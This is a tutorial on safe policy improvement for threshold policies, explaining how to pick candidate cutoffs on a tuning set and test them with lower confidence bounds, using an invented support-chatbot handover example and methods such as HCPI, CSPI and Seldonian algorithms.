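# Choosing which decision thresholds to put through a safety test when tuning data is scarce

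## The problem and the two-stage procedure

A cutoff policy, also called a threshold policy, is a decision rule that takes an action whenever a score reaches a fixed value, the cutoff. Doctors follow one when they prescribe statins to patients whose cholesterol is above a certain level. Crippa (2024), in *Regret Analysis in Threshold Policy Design*, lists welfare programmes, taxation and clinical medicine among the fields that use such rules. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, study a related case in American courts, where a fixed formula gives judges a risk score and a recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Once the score exists, designing the policy means choosing the cutoff. For statins, Marinescu, Triantafillou and Kording (2022), in *Regression discontinuity threshold optimization*, ask which cholesterol cutoff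 would give patients the most quality-adjusted life years.

An organisation that wants to change a cutoff usually has one in use already, called the baseline. The baseline may be above every possible score, so that the system never acts, or below every score, so that it always acts. A new cutoff may be better or worse than the baseline, and past data can only estimate which. A bad change can cost money or hurt people, and even a neutral one takes work. In research on *safe policy improvement*, the organisation therefore adopts a new cutoff only if a statistical test shows, with a small chance of error agreed in advance, that it beats the baseline.

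Choosing a cutoff by its estimated gain alone can fail badly. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) simulated a treatment that lowered the average outcome by 0.25 at every score, so the best policy was to treat nobody, and they made the outcomes far noisier than the effect. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain produced a policy worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time. (Their text gives the sample size as 12,000, but the figure caption gives it as 2,000.) They designed this setting to be hostile, and every change from the baseline in it is a mistake, so the result doesn't show how often developers go wrong in practice. But the problem is general, because among many noisy estimates, at least one will often be above zero by luck.

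### The quantities involved

Suppose a support chatbot computes a risk score for each case and hands the case to a human when the score is at or above a cutoff $c$. This example and its figures are invented. The baseline cutoff $c_0$ is above every possible score, so the chatbot currently hands over no cases. In 2,000 past cases, the developer flipped a fair coin to decide whether a human took over, regardless of the score, and recorded how well each case ended, in points, after deducting the cost of the human's time.

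The *average outcome* under a cutoff is the mean result over all the cases the system will meet, if that cutoff decides which of them go to a human:

$$V(c) = \mathbb{E}[Y(c)],$$

where $Y(c)$ is the outcome of a single case under cutoff $c$. The *improvement* is the difference from the baseline:

$$\tau(c) = V(c) - V(c_0).$$

Nobody can observe $\tau(c)$ directly, because each past case either went to a human or did not, and the outcome of the alternative is unknown. The coin solves this problem by making the cases that went to a human comparable, on average, with those that did not. Two cutoffs differ only on cases whose scores fall between them, so all other cases contribute zero. In the simplest version, a case between the cutoffs that is at or above the new one contributes $+2Y$ if a human took it and $-2Y$ if not. The factor of two is needed because each kind of outcome is observed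 only half the time. The mean of these contributions over all cases, including the zeros, is the estimated improvement $\hat\tau(c)$. Cho and colleagues use a refined version that reduces noise by also using predictions of the outcome.

How far the estimate may lie from the truth depends on its *standard error*:

$$\mathrm{SE}(c) = \frac{s(c)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s(c)$ is the standard deviation of the per-case contributions and $n$ the number of cases. People often confuse the two. As Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains, the standard deviation describes the spread of the data, while the standard error describes the precision of the mean. More cases leave the spread roughly where it was and shrink the standard error, but slowly: halving it takes four times as many cases.

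The developer sets aside 400 of the 2,000 cases for choosing cutoffs and keeps the other 1,600 for testing them. The developer is considering three cutoffs, called near, middle and far after their distance from the baseline. The estimated improvements in the table come from the 400 cases.

| Candidate | Cases handed over | Estimated improvement | Per-case standard deviation | Standard error, 400 cases | Standard error, 1,600 cases |
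|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | top 10% | 0.30 | 3.16 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| Middle | top 40% | 0.50 | 6.32 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| Far | top 90% | 0.55 | 9.49 | 0.474 | 0.237 |

The standard deviations rise down the table because a lower cutoff changes the handling of more cases, leaving fewer zeros in the average. If the contributions of the affected cases have a typical size of 10 points, the standard deviation is about 10 times the square root of the share handed over, which matches the column. The gains level off as the cutoff falls. The gain per case handed over is 3 points for near, 1.25 for middle and about 0.6 for far. Going from middle to far sends another half of all cases to a human and adds an estimated 0.05 points, a difference that noise of this size could easily produce or reverse.

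Far therefore has the highest estimated gain but the weakest evidence of one. On the 400 cases, its estimate is 1.2 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.6 for middle and 1.9 for near. A rule for choosing which thresholds to test has to weigh the size of the gain against the chance of proving it.

The *error tolerance*, written $\gamma$, is the largest probability of ending up with a worse cutoff that the developer will accept. If $\hat c$ is the cutoff in force once the procedure is over, the requirement is

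$$\Pr\big(V(\hat c) < V(c_0)\big) \le \gamma.$$

The chatbot's developer sets $\gamma$ at 0.05. Cho and colleagues define the requirement in the limit as the amount of data grows, so it holds only approximately with a finite sample.

The requirement means that if the developer could repeat the whole procedure on many fresh datasets, at most 5% of the runs would end with the developer using a cutoff worse than the baseline. This probability comes from which cases happen to enter the data, because whether a given cutoff is better than the baseline is a fixed fact. The requirement does not mean that a cutoff that has passed the test has a 95% chance of being better. If every candidate is worse than the baseline, for example, every pass is a mistake, and the procedure meets the requirement by passing a candidate in at most 5% of runs.

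The tool for meeting the requirement is the *lower confidence bound*, a cautious reading of the estimate that exceeds the true improvement with probability at most $\gamma$. For large samples the usual formula is

$$L(c) = \hat\tau(c) - z_{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{SE}(c),$$

where $z_{1-\gamma}$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $1-\gamma$, or 1.645 for a tolerance of 0.05. A candidate passes the *safety test* if its lower bound is above zero. Suppose near's estimate came out at 0.30 again on the 1,600 test cases. Its bound would be 0.30 − 1.645 × 0.079 = 0.17, and near would pass.

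### The procedure

The two-stage procedure chooses the candidates on one part of the data and tests them on the other.

1. The developer splits the past cases at random into a small tuning set and a larger test set.
2. On the tuning set, the developer estimates the improvement and its standard error for every cutoff under consideration, and picks one or more candidates.
3. On the test set, the developer estimates the improvement of each candidate afresh and computes its lower confidence bound.
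4. If a candidate's bound is above zero, it may replace the baseline. If no candidate passes, the baseline stays in force.

When several candidate cutoffs pass, Cho and colleagues re-estimate their improvements on all the data and adopt the one with the highest estimate. Reusing the tuning cases here does not weaken the guarantee, because each of these cutoffs has already passed the safety test using bounds computed on the test set.

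The example uses one part of the data for tuning and four for testing, the same split as *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which Cho and colleagues also kept. Developers give the test set more data because a test on few cases seldom passes any candidate. But the tuning set then has a quarter as many cases as the test set, so its standard errors are twice as large, and the developer has to use much less precise estimates to choose which candidates to test.

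A run that ends with the baseline still in force is weak evidence that the baseline is best. The developer may have missed a better cutoff, or picked one that failed the test because there was too little data. A low error rate is also not enough to show that a method is useful, since a developer who never changed anything would have an error rate of zero. Procedures that stay within the tolerance should therefore be compared by their pass rate, which is how often they get a candidate through the test over repeated experiments, and by the average improvement they deliver.

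### Why the test needs data of its own

Without a correction, the guarantee fails if the developer computes a lower bound for every cutoff on all 2,000 cases and adopts any cutoff whose bound is above zero. Cho and colleagues call this practice hypothesis fishing. Keeping four-fifths of the data away from the search avoids it.

Thomas and colleagues explained the problem in 2015 with a search over just two candidates. Suppose both are very slightly worse than the baseline, and the developer tests both on the same data at a tolerance of 0.05. Each test has a probability of up to 5% of wrongly passing its candidate, so the probability of wrongly passing at least one can be as high as 10%, double the tolerance. If the two errors were independent, the maximum would be 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

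Testing more candidates raises the chance of a false pass. If 20 candidates with independent errors all fall just short of the baseline and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real cutoffs have correlated errors. A cutoff that hands over the top 40% of cases also hands over the top 10%, so the estimates for the middle and near cutoffs share some of their noise. This overlap lowers the chance of a false pass, but generally not to 5%.

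For the chatbot, the lower bounds on the 400 tuning cases are 0.04 for near, −0.02 for middle and −0.23 for far. Passing near on this result alone would be a mistake, because three cutoffs had a chance to produce a positive bound. If all three were slightly worse than the baseline, the probability that at least one of them would have a positive bound could be as high as 15%.

Testing the candidate on fresh data removes the problem. The tuning set determines the candidate, so the cutoff is fixed before the safety test, and luck in the tuning cases does not influence that cutoff's result on the test cases. A single test then errs with probability at most $\gamma$, however many cutoffs the developer considered beforehand. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial on methods of this kind, states that any way of computing the candidate will do if it does not use the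 safety-test data. A poor method, such as guessing, lowers the pass rate and the gain, but the guarantee still holds.

The protection covers one planned test. If near fails and the developer then tries middle on the same 1,600 cases, the developer has run a second test and needs to allow for it. A developer who sends several candidates to the test set together also needs to allow for multiple tests, and can do so with simultaneous bounds, which are lower bounds set low enough that all of them hold together with probability at least $1-\gamma$.

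### Where the procedure comes from

This line of work starts with a 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues. It introduced High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), a method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. The user sets a minimum level of performance and a tolerated probability of error. The algorithm searches for a candidate policy on a fifth of the data, tests it on the rest, and returns either that candidate or the message "No Solution Found". In their experiments, which included targeting advertisements with data from a large company, Thomas and colleagues set the minimum to the existing policy's estimated performance.

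Four years later Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, widened the idea from performance to any harm that a user can define, and credited HCPI with starting the research. They named the resulting algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a solution behaves badly, along with a tolerance $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ that learns from data $D$ is Seldonian if

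$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The constraint applies to the algorithm, over all the datasets it might receive, and the algorithm's designer must make sure that it holds. Users only need to say what they want to avoid. The example algorithms in the paper follow the same two stages and can also report that they found no solution. Because $g$ measures harm, the safety test computes an upper bound and checks that it is no higher than zero. Choosing a cutoff fits this scheme if $g(c)$ is $-\tau(c)$, the loss relative to the baseline, because an upper bound on the loss is below zero exactly when the corresponding lower bound on the improvement is above zero.

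One of their demonstrations adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A conventional learning algorithm often proposed treatment that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it still found improvements with one to five months of data. They present this as a proof of principle, a long way from clinical use. They call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it depends on reasonable but strictly false assumptions, such as that an average of finitely many cases is exactly normally distributed. The bound $L(c)$ above relies on an assumption of this kind.

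Cho and colleagues applied the procedure to cutoffs in a paper published as a preprint in 2024 and at the data-mining conference KDD in 2025. HCPI compares a candidate with a fixed number. They objected that when this number is an estimate of the baseline's performance, the test doesn't account for the uncertainty in it. Their tests directly bound the difference in performance between the candidate and the baseline. Calibrated Safe Policy Improvement (CSPI) sends one cutoff to the test set, and CSPI-MT, for "multiple testing", can send several.

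Later papers apply the scheme to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies candidate selection and a safety test to models trained on people's judgements of their answers. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies a system that draws several answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper's method draws more than one answer only when a simultaneous lower bound on the improvement is positive.

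Some researchers doubt that splitting the data is the best way to get the guarantee. *SNPL* (2025), on learning policies from digital experiments, argues that when effects are small relative to the noise, splitting often makes the choice of policy unstable or leaves the test with too little power. The chatbot's tuning set is an example, with standard errors from 0.158 to 0.474 against estimated gains of 0.30 to 0.55.

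## The safety test for a single cutoff

Suppose the developer has picked near as the only candidate, without looking at the 1,600 test cases. The test needs an estimate of near's improvement and a margin for noise. The developer can compute both in several ways, and the choice affects how often a good cutoff passes and how much the developer can trust a pass.

### Only the cases between the cutoffs count

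Let $Y_1$ be a case's outcome if a human takes it, $Y_0$ its outcome if the chatbot keeps it, and $S$ its risk score. The new cutoff $c$ is below the baseline $c_0$. Only a case between the two changes hands, and its outcome changes by $Y_1 - Y_0$. The improvement is therefore

$$\tau(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{c \le S < c_0\}\,(Y_1 - Y_0)\big] = p\,\Delta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is one for cases between the cutoffs and zero for the rest, $p$ is the share of cases between the cutoffs, and $\Delta$ is the average benefit of a handover among them. For near, $p$ is 0.10 and the estimate of $\Delta$ is 3 points, which gives 0.30. If the new cutoff is above the baseline, the cases in between move from humans to the chatbot and the sign reverses.

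The noise also comes from these cases. If their contributions have a typical (root-mean-square) size of $m$ points, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(c) \approx m\sqrt{p/n}.$$

Far affects nine times as many cases as near, so its standard error is three times as large.

Distance alone does not weaken the evidence, though. The improvement divided by its standard error is the signal-to-noise ratio, $\sqrt{np}\,\Delta/m$, which rises with $p$ if $\Delta$ stays the same. If a handover helped every case by 3 points, far would improve the average by 2.7 points, which would be 5.7 standard errors above zero on the tuning set. Its actual improvement is 1.2 standard errors above zero, because the estimated benefit per case drops from 3 points for near to about 0.6 for far.

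A pass is evidence about all the cases between the cutoffs taken together. When the baseline never acts, Cho and colleagues interpret a pass as a finding that the group above the new cutoff benefits on average, though parts of that group may not. Of the middle cutoff's estimated 0.50 points, 0.30 come from the top 10% of cases and only 0.20 from the next 30%. On 1,600 cases, the second part would have a standard error of about 0.137 and a lower bound just below zero. The middle cutoff could therefore pass easily against the baseline even if the evidence that it beats the near cutoff were too weak to pass.

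### Estimating the improvement

The developer sees only one of $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for each case. Let $A$ be 1 if a human took the case and 0 if not, and let $X$ be the features on record. The *propensity* $e(X)$ is the probability that a case with those features went to a human. The *inverse-propensity* estimate gives each case between the cutoffs the contribution

$$\frac{A\,Y}{e(X)} - \frac{(1-A)\,Y}{1-e(X)}$$

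and averages over all cases, with zeros for the others. Dividing by the probability makes up for the cases that went the other way. If humans took one in five cases of some type, each of those counts five times. With a fair coin both probabilities are one half, which gives the $+2Y$ and $-2Y$ of the simplest version.

High Confidence Policy Improvement uses the same idea for sequences of actions. Each sequence's weight is the product of one ratio per step, so a few sequences can receive very large weights. Thomas and colleagues warn that the estimates often have a heavy upper tail. A cutoff involves only one decision per case, so each weight is a single ratio, which is at most two if a fair coin made the decision.

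Even so, the inverse-propensity estimate is noisier than it needs to be. Suppose the outcomes of cases between middle and the baseline average 5 points, no matter who handles them, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true improvement is zero, but the contributions cluster around +10 and −10, and on 1,600 cases their average has a standard error of about 0.16. Nearly all of this noise comes from the average level of the outcomes, which a model could have predicted.

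The *doubly robust* estimate, which CSPI uses, starts from such a model. Let $\hat\mu(1,X)$ and $\hat\mu(0,X)$ be its predictions of the outcome with and without a human, and $\hat e(X)$ the known or estimated propensity. Each case between the cutoffs then contributes $\hat\psi_1 - \hat\psi_0$, where

$$\hat\psi_1 = \hat\mu(1,X) + \frac{A\,\big(Y-\hat\mu(1,X)\big)}{\hat e(X)}, \qquad \hat\psi_0 = \hat\mu(0,X) + \frac{(1-A)\,\big(Y-\hat\mu(0,X)\big)}{1-\hat e(X)}.$$

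The first term in each expression is a prediction, and the second corrects it wherever the developer saw the outcome. Suppose the model predicts 6 points with a human and 4 without, the coin flip sends the case to a human, and the case ends with 7 points. Then $\hat\psi_1$ is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, $\hat\psi_0$ is 4, and the case contributes 8 − 4 = 4 points. Under the inverse-propensity estimate, it would contribute 14. In the example with outcomes around 5, a model that always predicted 5 would cut the standard error from 0.16 to about 0.03.

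A poor outcome model does not bias the result when the developer knows the propensities. If the model's predictions are 2 points too high, the corrections average −2 points and cancel the error. A correct outcome model likewise makes up for wrong propensities, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. When both are estimated from data, the bias depends on the product of their errors. Cho and colleagues require that product to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each error can shrink more slowly than that on its own.

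The prediction for each case must come from a model fitted without it. A flexible model can fit the noise in its training cases, which makes its errors on them look too small. Cho and colleagues therefore divide the test set into several folds and predict the outcomes in each fold with models fitted on the others. Under their conditions, no estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance than theirs in large samples. The practical gain depends on how well the model predicts. The chatbot's standard errors come from the simple estimate, and a good outcome model would reduce them.

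Both estimates rest on three assumptions. One is that the recorded features account for any link between who handled a case and how it would have ended. Assigning cases by coin flip guarantees this. If staff had instead chosen the angriest customers for human handling without recording the anger, the cases people handled would look worse than they should, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

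For every kind of case, there must also have been some chance that the chatbot would keep it and some chance that it would pass it to a human. If the chatbot had always kept refund requests, the data could not show how humans deal with them.

The last assumption is that how one case is handled does not affect the outcome of another. The coin flips do not ensure that this holds. Humans took half of all cases during the experiment, but they would take 90% under far. A busier team might do worse work, in which case the past data would make far look better than it is.

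### Three kinds of lower bound

The developer now needs a margin to subtract from the estimate. CSPI uses $z_{1-\gamma}$ standard errors, where $z_{1-\gamma}$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. *Safety Test*, from the University of Massachusetts tutorial, replaces $z$ with the corresponding value of Student's t-distribution, which is slightly larger because the standard deviation is also estimated from the data. The difference matters with a few dozen cases but is negligible with 1,600, where the t value is 1.646 and the $z$ value is 1.645.

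Both formulas treat the average of the contributions as normally distributed. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, but for a finite sample it is exact only if the contributions themselves are normal. A *concentration inequality* does without the assumption. The best-known one, Hoeffding's, needs only independent values and limits $a$ and $b$ that no contribution can cross. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, give the upper version. The lower one is its mirror image:

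$$L_{\mathrm{H}}(c) = \hat\tau(c) - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

This bound exceeds the true improvement with probability at most $\gamma$ at every sample size. Its margin is wide because the formula uses the full range of the contributions, however rarely they come near the ends of that range. A later inequality by Maurer and Pontil also uses the measured spread and is usually tighter when the sample is large and the spread is small compared with the range.

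If the chatbot's outcomes always lie between 0 and 10 points, the contributions of the simple estimate lie between −20 and 20. The table gives the margin for each candidate on 1,600 test cases at a tolerance of 0.05. The last column gives the number of test cases "near" would need to just pass with an estimate of 0.30.

| Lower bound | Near | Middle | Far | Test cases for near to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
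| Hoeffding | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | about 26,600 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.86 | about 2,600 |
| Normal | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.39 | about 300 |

If the test set gave the same estimates as the tuning data (0.30, 0.50 and 0.55), each candidate would pass when tested alone with the normal bound, but none would pass with either inequality.

Tighter guaranteed bounds exist. Phan and colleagues prove that one of theirs is never looser than Hoeffding's at commonly used tolerances. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) studied a bound that was often as tight as earlier methods with ten times the data, but Phan and colleagues note that nobody has proved its coverage.

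The *bootstrap* uses resampling instead of the normal assumption. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and records its average. After about 2,000 repetitions, the spread of these averages approximates the uncertainty in the original estimate, and a low percentile serves as the lower bound. Thomas and colleagues used a version called BCa, which adjusts the percentile for bias and skew. The bootstrap is also only approximately valid. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports its main results with Hoeffding's inequality, which is exact but often conservative, and adds bootstrap results that require mild large-sample assumptions.

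To compare the three approaches, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a gamma distribution with a long upper tail, like that of their weighted estimates. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values, with 100,000 trials, and counted how often each bound exceeded the true mean. The bound from their concentration inequality, which caps very large values to limit their influence, never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate was below the allowed 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

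A bound with no errors in 100,000 trials is safe, but it is stricter than necessary when the developer had accepted a 5% error rate, and so it misses improvements. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated control problem, Thomas and colleagues found that the method using the concentration inequality never changed the policy when it had 50 recorded attempts to learn from. With 5,000 attempts, all three methods reached an optimal policy.

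However, the gamma simulation favours the t-test because the distribution's long tail is on the high side. When a sample from such a distribution has an average that is too high, it usually contains several very large values, which also inflate the standard error and pull the lower bound back down. If the tail instead consists of rare, large losses, a sample that misses them has an average that is too high and a standard error that is too small, which raises the lower bound further. Thomas and colleagues caution that the t-test and the bootstrap can exceed the tolerance for some distributions.

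A harmful cutoff can pass the test when its large losses are rare. Suppose a handover gains 0.1 points in 199 cases out of 200 and loses 30 points in the other, so it does harm on average. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the developer could see each gain or loss directly. Near affects only about 160 of the 1,600 test cases, so there is about a 45% chance that none of them is a large loss. In that case, the developer would see 160 small gains and no losses, and near would pass with the normal bound. It would also pass with the bootstrap, because resampling cannot produce a loss that is missing from the data. Hoeffding's bound would reject it, but only because the developer had to state in advance that a loss of 30 points was possible.

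Milder failures occur in ordinary data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations of language models with right-or-wrong answers. With 100 questions, 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. When a model got every question right, or every question wrong, the standard error was zero and the interval shrank to a point. Bowyer et al. recommend methods designed for yes-or-no data, but these do not apply directly to a cutoff's positive and negative contributions.

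The normal bound is a reasonable choice for the chatbot because the outcome scale rules out a loss of 30 points, the coin flip keeps the weights at two, and even the near cutoff affects about 160 cases. A cutoff that changed the handling of only 1% of cases would affect about 16, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. Cho and colleagues chose the normal bound because concentration inequalities are conservative and the bootstrap is slow with many cutoffs.

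### What a pass means

The error tolerance covers all runs, including those that change nothing, so the share of adopted cutoffs that are worse than the baseline can be much higher than the tolerance. That share depends on which candidates developers send to the test.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 developers each test one candidate cutoff at a tolerance of 0.05. One candidate in ten is better than the baseline, and these pass half the time. The rest are very slightly worse and pass 5% of the time. So 50 of the 100 better candidates pass, as do 45 of the 900 worse ones. The developers adopt 95 new cutoffs, of which 45, or 47%, are worse than the baseline. The procedure still meets its guarantee, because only 45 of the 1,000 runs, or 4.5%, ended with a worse cutoff.

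In general, if a share $q$ of tested candidates are better and pass with probability $r$, and the others pass with probability $\gamma$, Bayes' rule gives the share of adoptions that are mistakes:

$$\frac{\gamma\,(1-q)}{\gamma\,(1-q) + r\,q}.$$

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call this share the false positive risk. They found software vendors and textbook writers who mistook the significance threshold for it. They also collected published estimates of how often ideas tested in online experiments succeed, from 33% at Microsoft to 8% for Airbnb's search. They call these ballpark estimates because nobody knows the true rates. If tests detect a real improvement 80% of the time, these rates imply that 5.9% to 26.4% of apparent successes are false. For a success rate of 10% and a detection rate of 50%, they get 31% rather than 47% because they use two-sided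 tests, in which only 2.5% of ideas with no effect look like improvements.

The 47% is also a worst case for this mix of candidates, because it is calculated as if all the worse ones were just below the baseline. If their true improvements were one standard error below zero, they would pass about 0.4% of the time, and the share of mistakes would fall to about 7%.

A developer can reduce the share of adoptions that are mistakes in several ways. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 would cut the share from 47% to about 27%, but real improvements would then pass only a quarter of the time. Keeping the original tolerance and using four times as many test cases would cut it to 32%, and real improvements would pass 95% of the time. Sending a higher proportion of real improvements to the test has a larger effect. If half the candidates were real improvements, only 9% of adoptions would be mistakes, even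 with the original test.

*SNPL* reports errors as a share of the changes made, so its highest error rate for approximate bounds on small samples, 0.44, is not directly comparable with a tolerance set over all runs.

### What no test on past data covers

Every bound in the table describes the population that produced the past cases. Thomas and colleagues assume that the future resembles the past, and say that the guarantee is only approximate where it does not. They mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. They add that treating the average as normally distributed may be a minor error compared with assuming that the world stays the same. If so, a developer who expects change would gain little from switching to a stricter bound.

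For the chatbot, the change could come from a new product or a new version of the chatbot. Suppose the near cutoff passes with a lower bound of 0.17, and after an update the chatbot does 1 point better than humans, on average, on the cases this cutoff hands over. The cutoff now lowers the average outcome by 0.1 points. Cases from before the update would not reveal this, however many the developer had. The mix of cases can also shift. The cutoff is a fixed score, but the share of cases above it can change, so a cutoff that handed over 10% of last year's cases may hand over 25% of next year's.

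The test also can't detect harms that the outcome doesn't measure. The chatbot's points record how well a case ended. If they don't reflect whether private information leaked during a handover, a cutoff that causes more leaks can pass. *SNPL* addresses this for harms that somebody has thought of and measured. It separates the goal, which the developer wants to raise, from *guardrail* outcomes, which must not get worse by more than a set amount. In its application to text-message notifications, user retention had to rise, and delivery costs could increase by no more than half. A policy passes only if the bounds for all the guardrails hold at the same time.

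Even when the test measures the right outcome, the average can hide harm to some cases. If a new cutoff gains 1 point for 90% of the affected cases and loses 5 points for the other 10%, the average gain is 0.4 points, and with enough data the cutoff will pass. If the cases that lose belong to an identifiable group, such as customers who write in a second language, the developer can treat that group's average outcome as a guardrail and test it separately. The group has fewer cases, so its standard error will be larger and the cutoff will have a harder time passing.

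## Scoring cutoffs by their chance of passing and their expected gain

The developer first has to use the 400 tuning cases to choose a candidate cutoff for the safety test. The near cutoff is almost sure to pass but would add little, while the far one might add more, but its gain is harder to prove.

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, plot this trade-off as each option's estimated gain against its standard error. They call an option efficient if no other option has both a higher estimate and a smaller standard error. Near, middle and far are all efficient. A fourth cutoff with an estimate of 0.45 and more noise than middle would be inefficient. The developer could drop it because middle would beat it under every rule in this section. Choosing among the efficient cutoffs is harder because the developer has to decide how much gain to give up for a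 better chance of passing.

### Predicting the chance of passing

On the test set, a candidate's estimate will vary around its true improvement $\tau(c)$, approximately normally, with standard error $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}(c)$. The candidate passes if the estimate is more than $z_{1-\gamma}$ standard errors above zero. The chance of that is

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau(c)}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}(c)} - z_{1-\gamma}\right),$$

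where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

The developer doesn't know $\tau(c)$ or the standard error, but the tuning set provides estimates of both. Putting them into the formula gives the *plug-in* pass probability:

$$\hat P(c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\tau(c)}{s(c)/\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}} - z_{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The improvement $\hat\tau(c)$ and the per-case standard deviation $s(c)$ come from the tuning set, but $n_{\text{test}}$ is the size of the test set, because the candidate has to pass there. Cho and colleagues write the formula differently, but their version gives the same number. For middle, the estimate of 0.50 is 3.16 test-set standard errors above zero. Subtracting 1.645 leaves 1.52, and a standard normal variable falls below 1.52 about 94% of the time.

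A cutoff with no true effect passes 5% of the time, which is the tolerance. A cutoff whose true improvement equals the margin the test subtracts (1.645 standard errors) passes half the time. To pass 90% of the time, a cutoff needs a true improvement of about 2.93 standard errors, which is 0.23 points for near, 0.46 for middle and 0.69 for far. The estimates for near and middle are above these values, but far's estimate of 0.55 is well below its value.

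A stricter tolerance lowers every pass probability, most of all for the noisier candidates. At a tolerance of 0.01, $z$ rises to 2.326, and the pass probability falls from 0.98 to 0.93 for near, from 0.94 to 0.80 for middle, and from 0.75 to 0.50 for far.

### Three rules for choosing one candidate

The rule in High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI) starts from a predicted lower bound. Thomas and colleagues compute this bound from the mean and spread of the tuning data, using the number of cases in the test set as the sample size.

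1. For each cutoff, compute the predicted bound $\hat\tau(c) - z_{1-\gamma}\,s(c)/\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}$.
2. Among the cutoffs whose predicted bound is at least zero, choose the one with the highest estimated improvement.
3. If every predicted bound is negative, choose the cutoff with the highest one.

The zero in these steps comes from Cho and colleagues, who adapted the rule to differences from the baseline.

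CSPI's rule replaces the yes-or-no check with the pass probability itself.

1. For each cutoff, compute $\hat P(c)$.
2. Multiply it by the estimated improvement $\hat\tau(c)$.
3. Choose the cutoff with the largest product.

The remaining rule chooses the cutoff with the highest probability of passing, regardless of the size of the gain. Cho and colleagues use it only to find the first candidate for CSPI-MT, which then adds cutoffs with larger estimated gains.

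The three rules choose three different cutoffs for the chatbot:

| Candidate | Estimated improvement | Predicted bound | Pass probability | Product | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.30 | pass probability alone |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.47 | CSPI |
| Far | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.41 | HCPI |

All three predicted bounds are positive, so HCPI's rule compares only the estimated gains and selects far, which has the highest. CSPI's rule selects middle. Moving from near to middle raises the estimated gain by two-thirds and lowers the pass probability by only about 5%, whereas moving from middle to far raises the gain by 10% and lowers the pass probability by 20%.

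HCPI's rule treats far and near as equally likely to pass, although far has one chance in four of failing. A predicted bound of exactly zero means a 50% chance of passing, so the rule selects the cutoff with the highest estimate among those with at least that chance. Small changes in the predicted bound near zero can therefore change the choice. At a tolerance of 0.01, far's predicted bound is −0.002, so the developer would test middle instead. Cho and colleagues chose a continuous probability because it gives a finer estimate of whether a candidate will pass. They found that CSPI passed the test more often than HCPI, though the two methods also differ in how they estimate the improvement.

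The size of the test set affects the rules differently. In the next table, the tuning estimates stay the same and only the number of test cases changes.

| Test cases | HCPI | CSPI | Pass probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | near | middle | near |
| 400 | near | middle | near |
| 1,600 | far | middle | near |
| 6,400 | far | far | near |

With 100 test cases, every predicted bound is negative, so HCPI's rule defaults to the cutoff with the highest bound, which is near. With 400, only near has a positive bound. With 1,600, all three bounds are positive, and the rule switches from near, the most cautious cutoff, to far, the least cautious. CSPI's rule switches from middle to far at about 2,600 test cases, once far's probability of passing has reached 90%.

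Choosing by pass probability alone selects the near cutoff whatever the test set size or tolerance, because the ranking depends only on $\hat\tau(c)/s(c)$. With 6,400 test cases, the plug-in formula gives the far cutoff a 99.9% chance of passing, yet this rule would still give up an estimated 0.25 points per case to avoid the 0.1% chance of failing. The rule is therefore a poor way to choose the only candidate, though it is sensible for choosing the first of several.

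### Related rules

Researchers have balanced gain against noise in other ways on similar problems. Chernozhukov and colleagues choose the option with the largest value of $\hat\tau(c) - k\,\mathrm{SE}(c)$, where $k$ sets the penalty for noise. If $k$ is zero, this is the option with the highest estimate. They set $k$ high enough for the bounds on all the options to hold simultaneously, so the winner's bound is valid without a separate test set. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* likewise picks the candidate with the highest simultaneous bound on its improvement.

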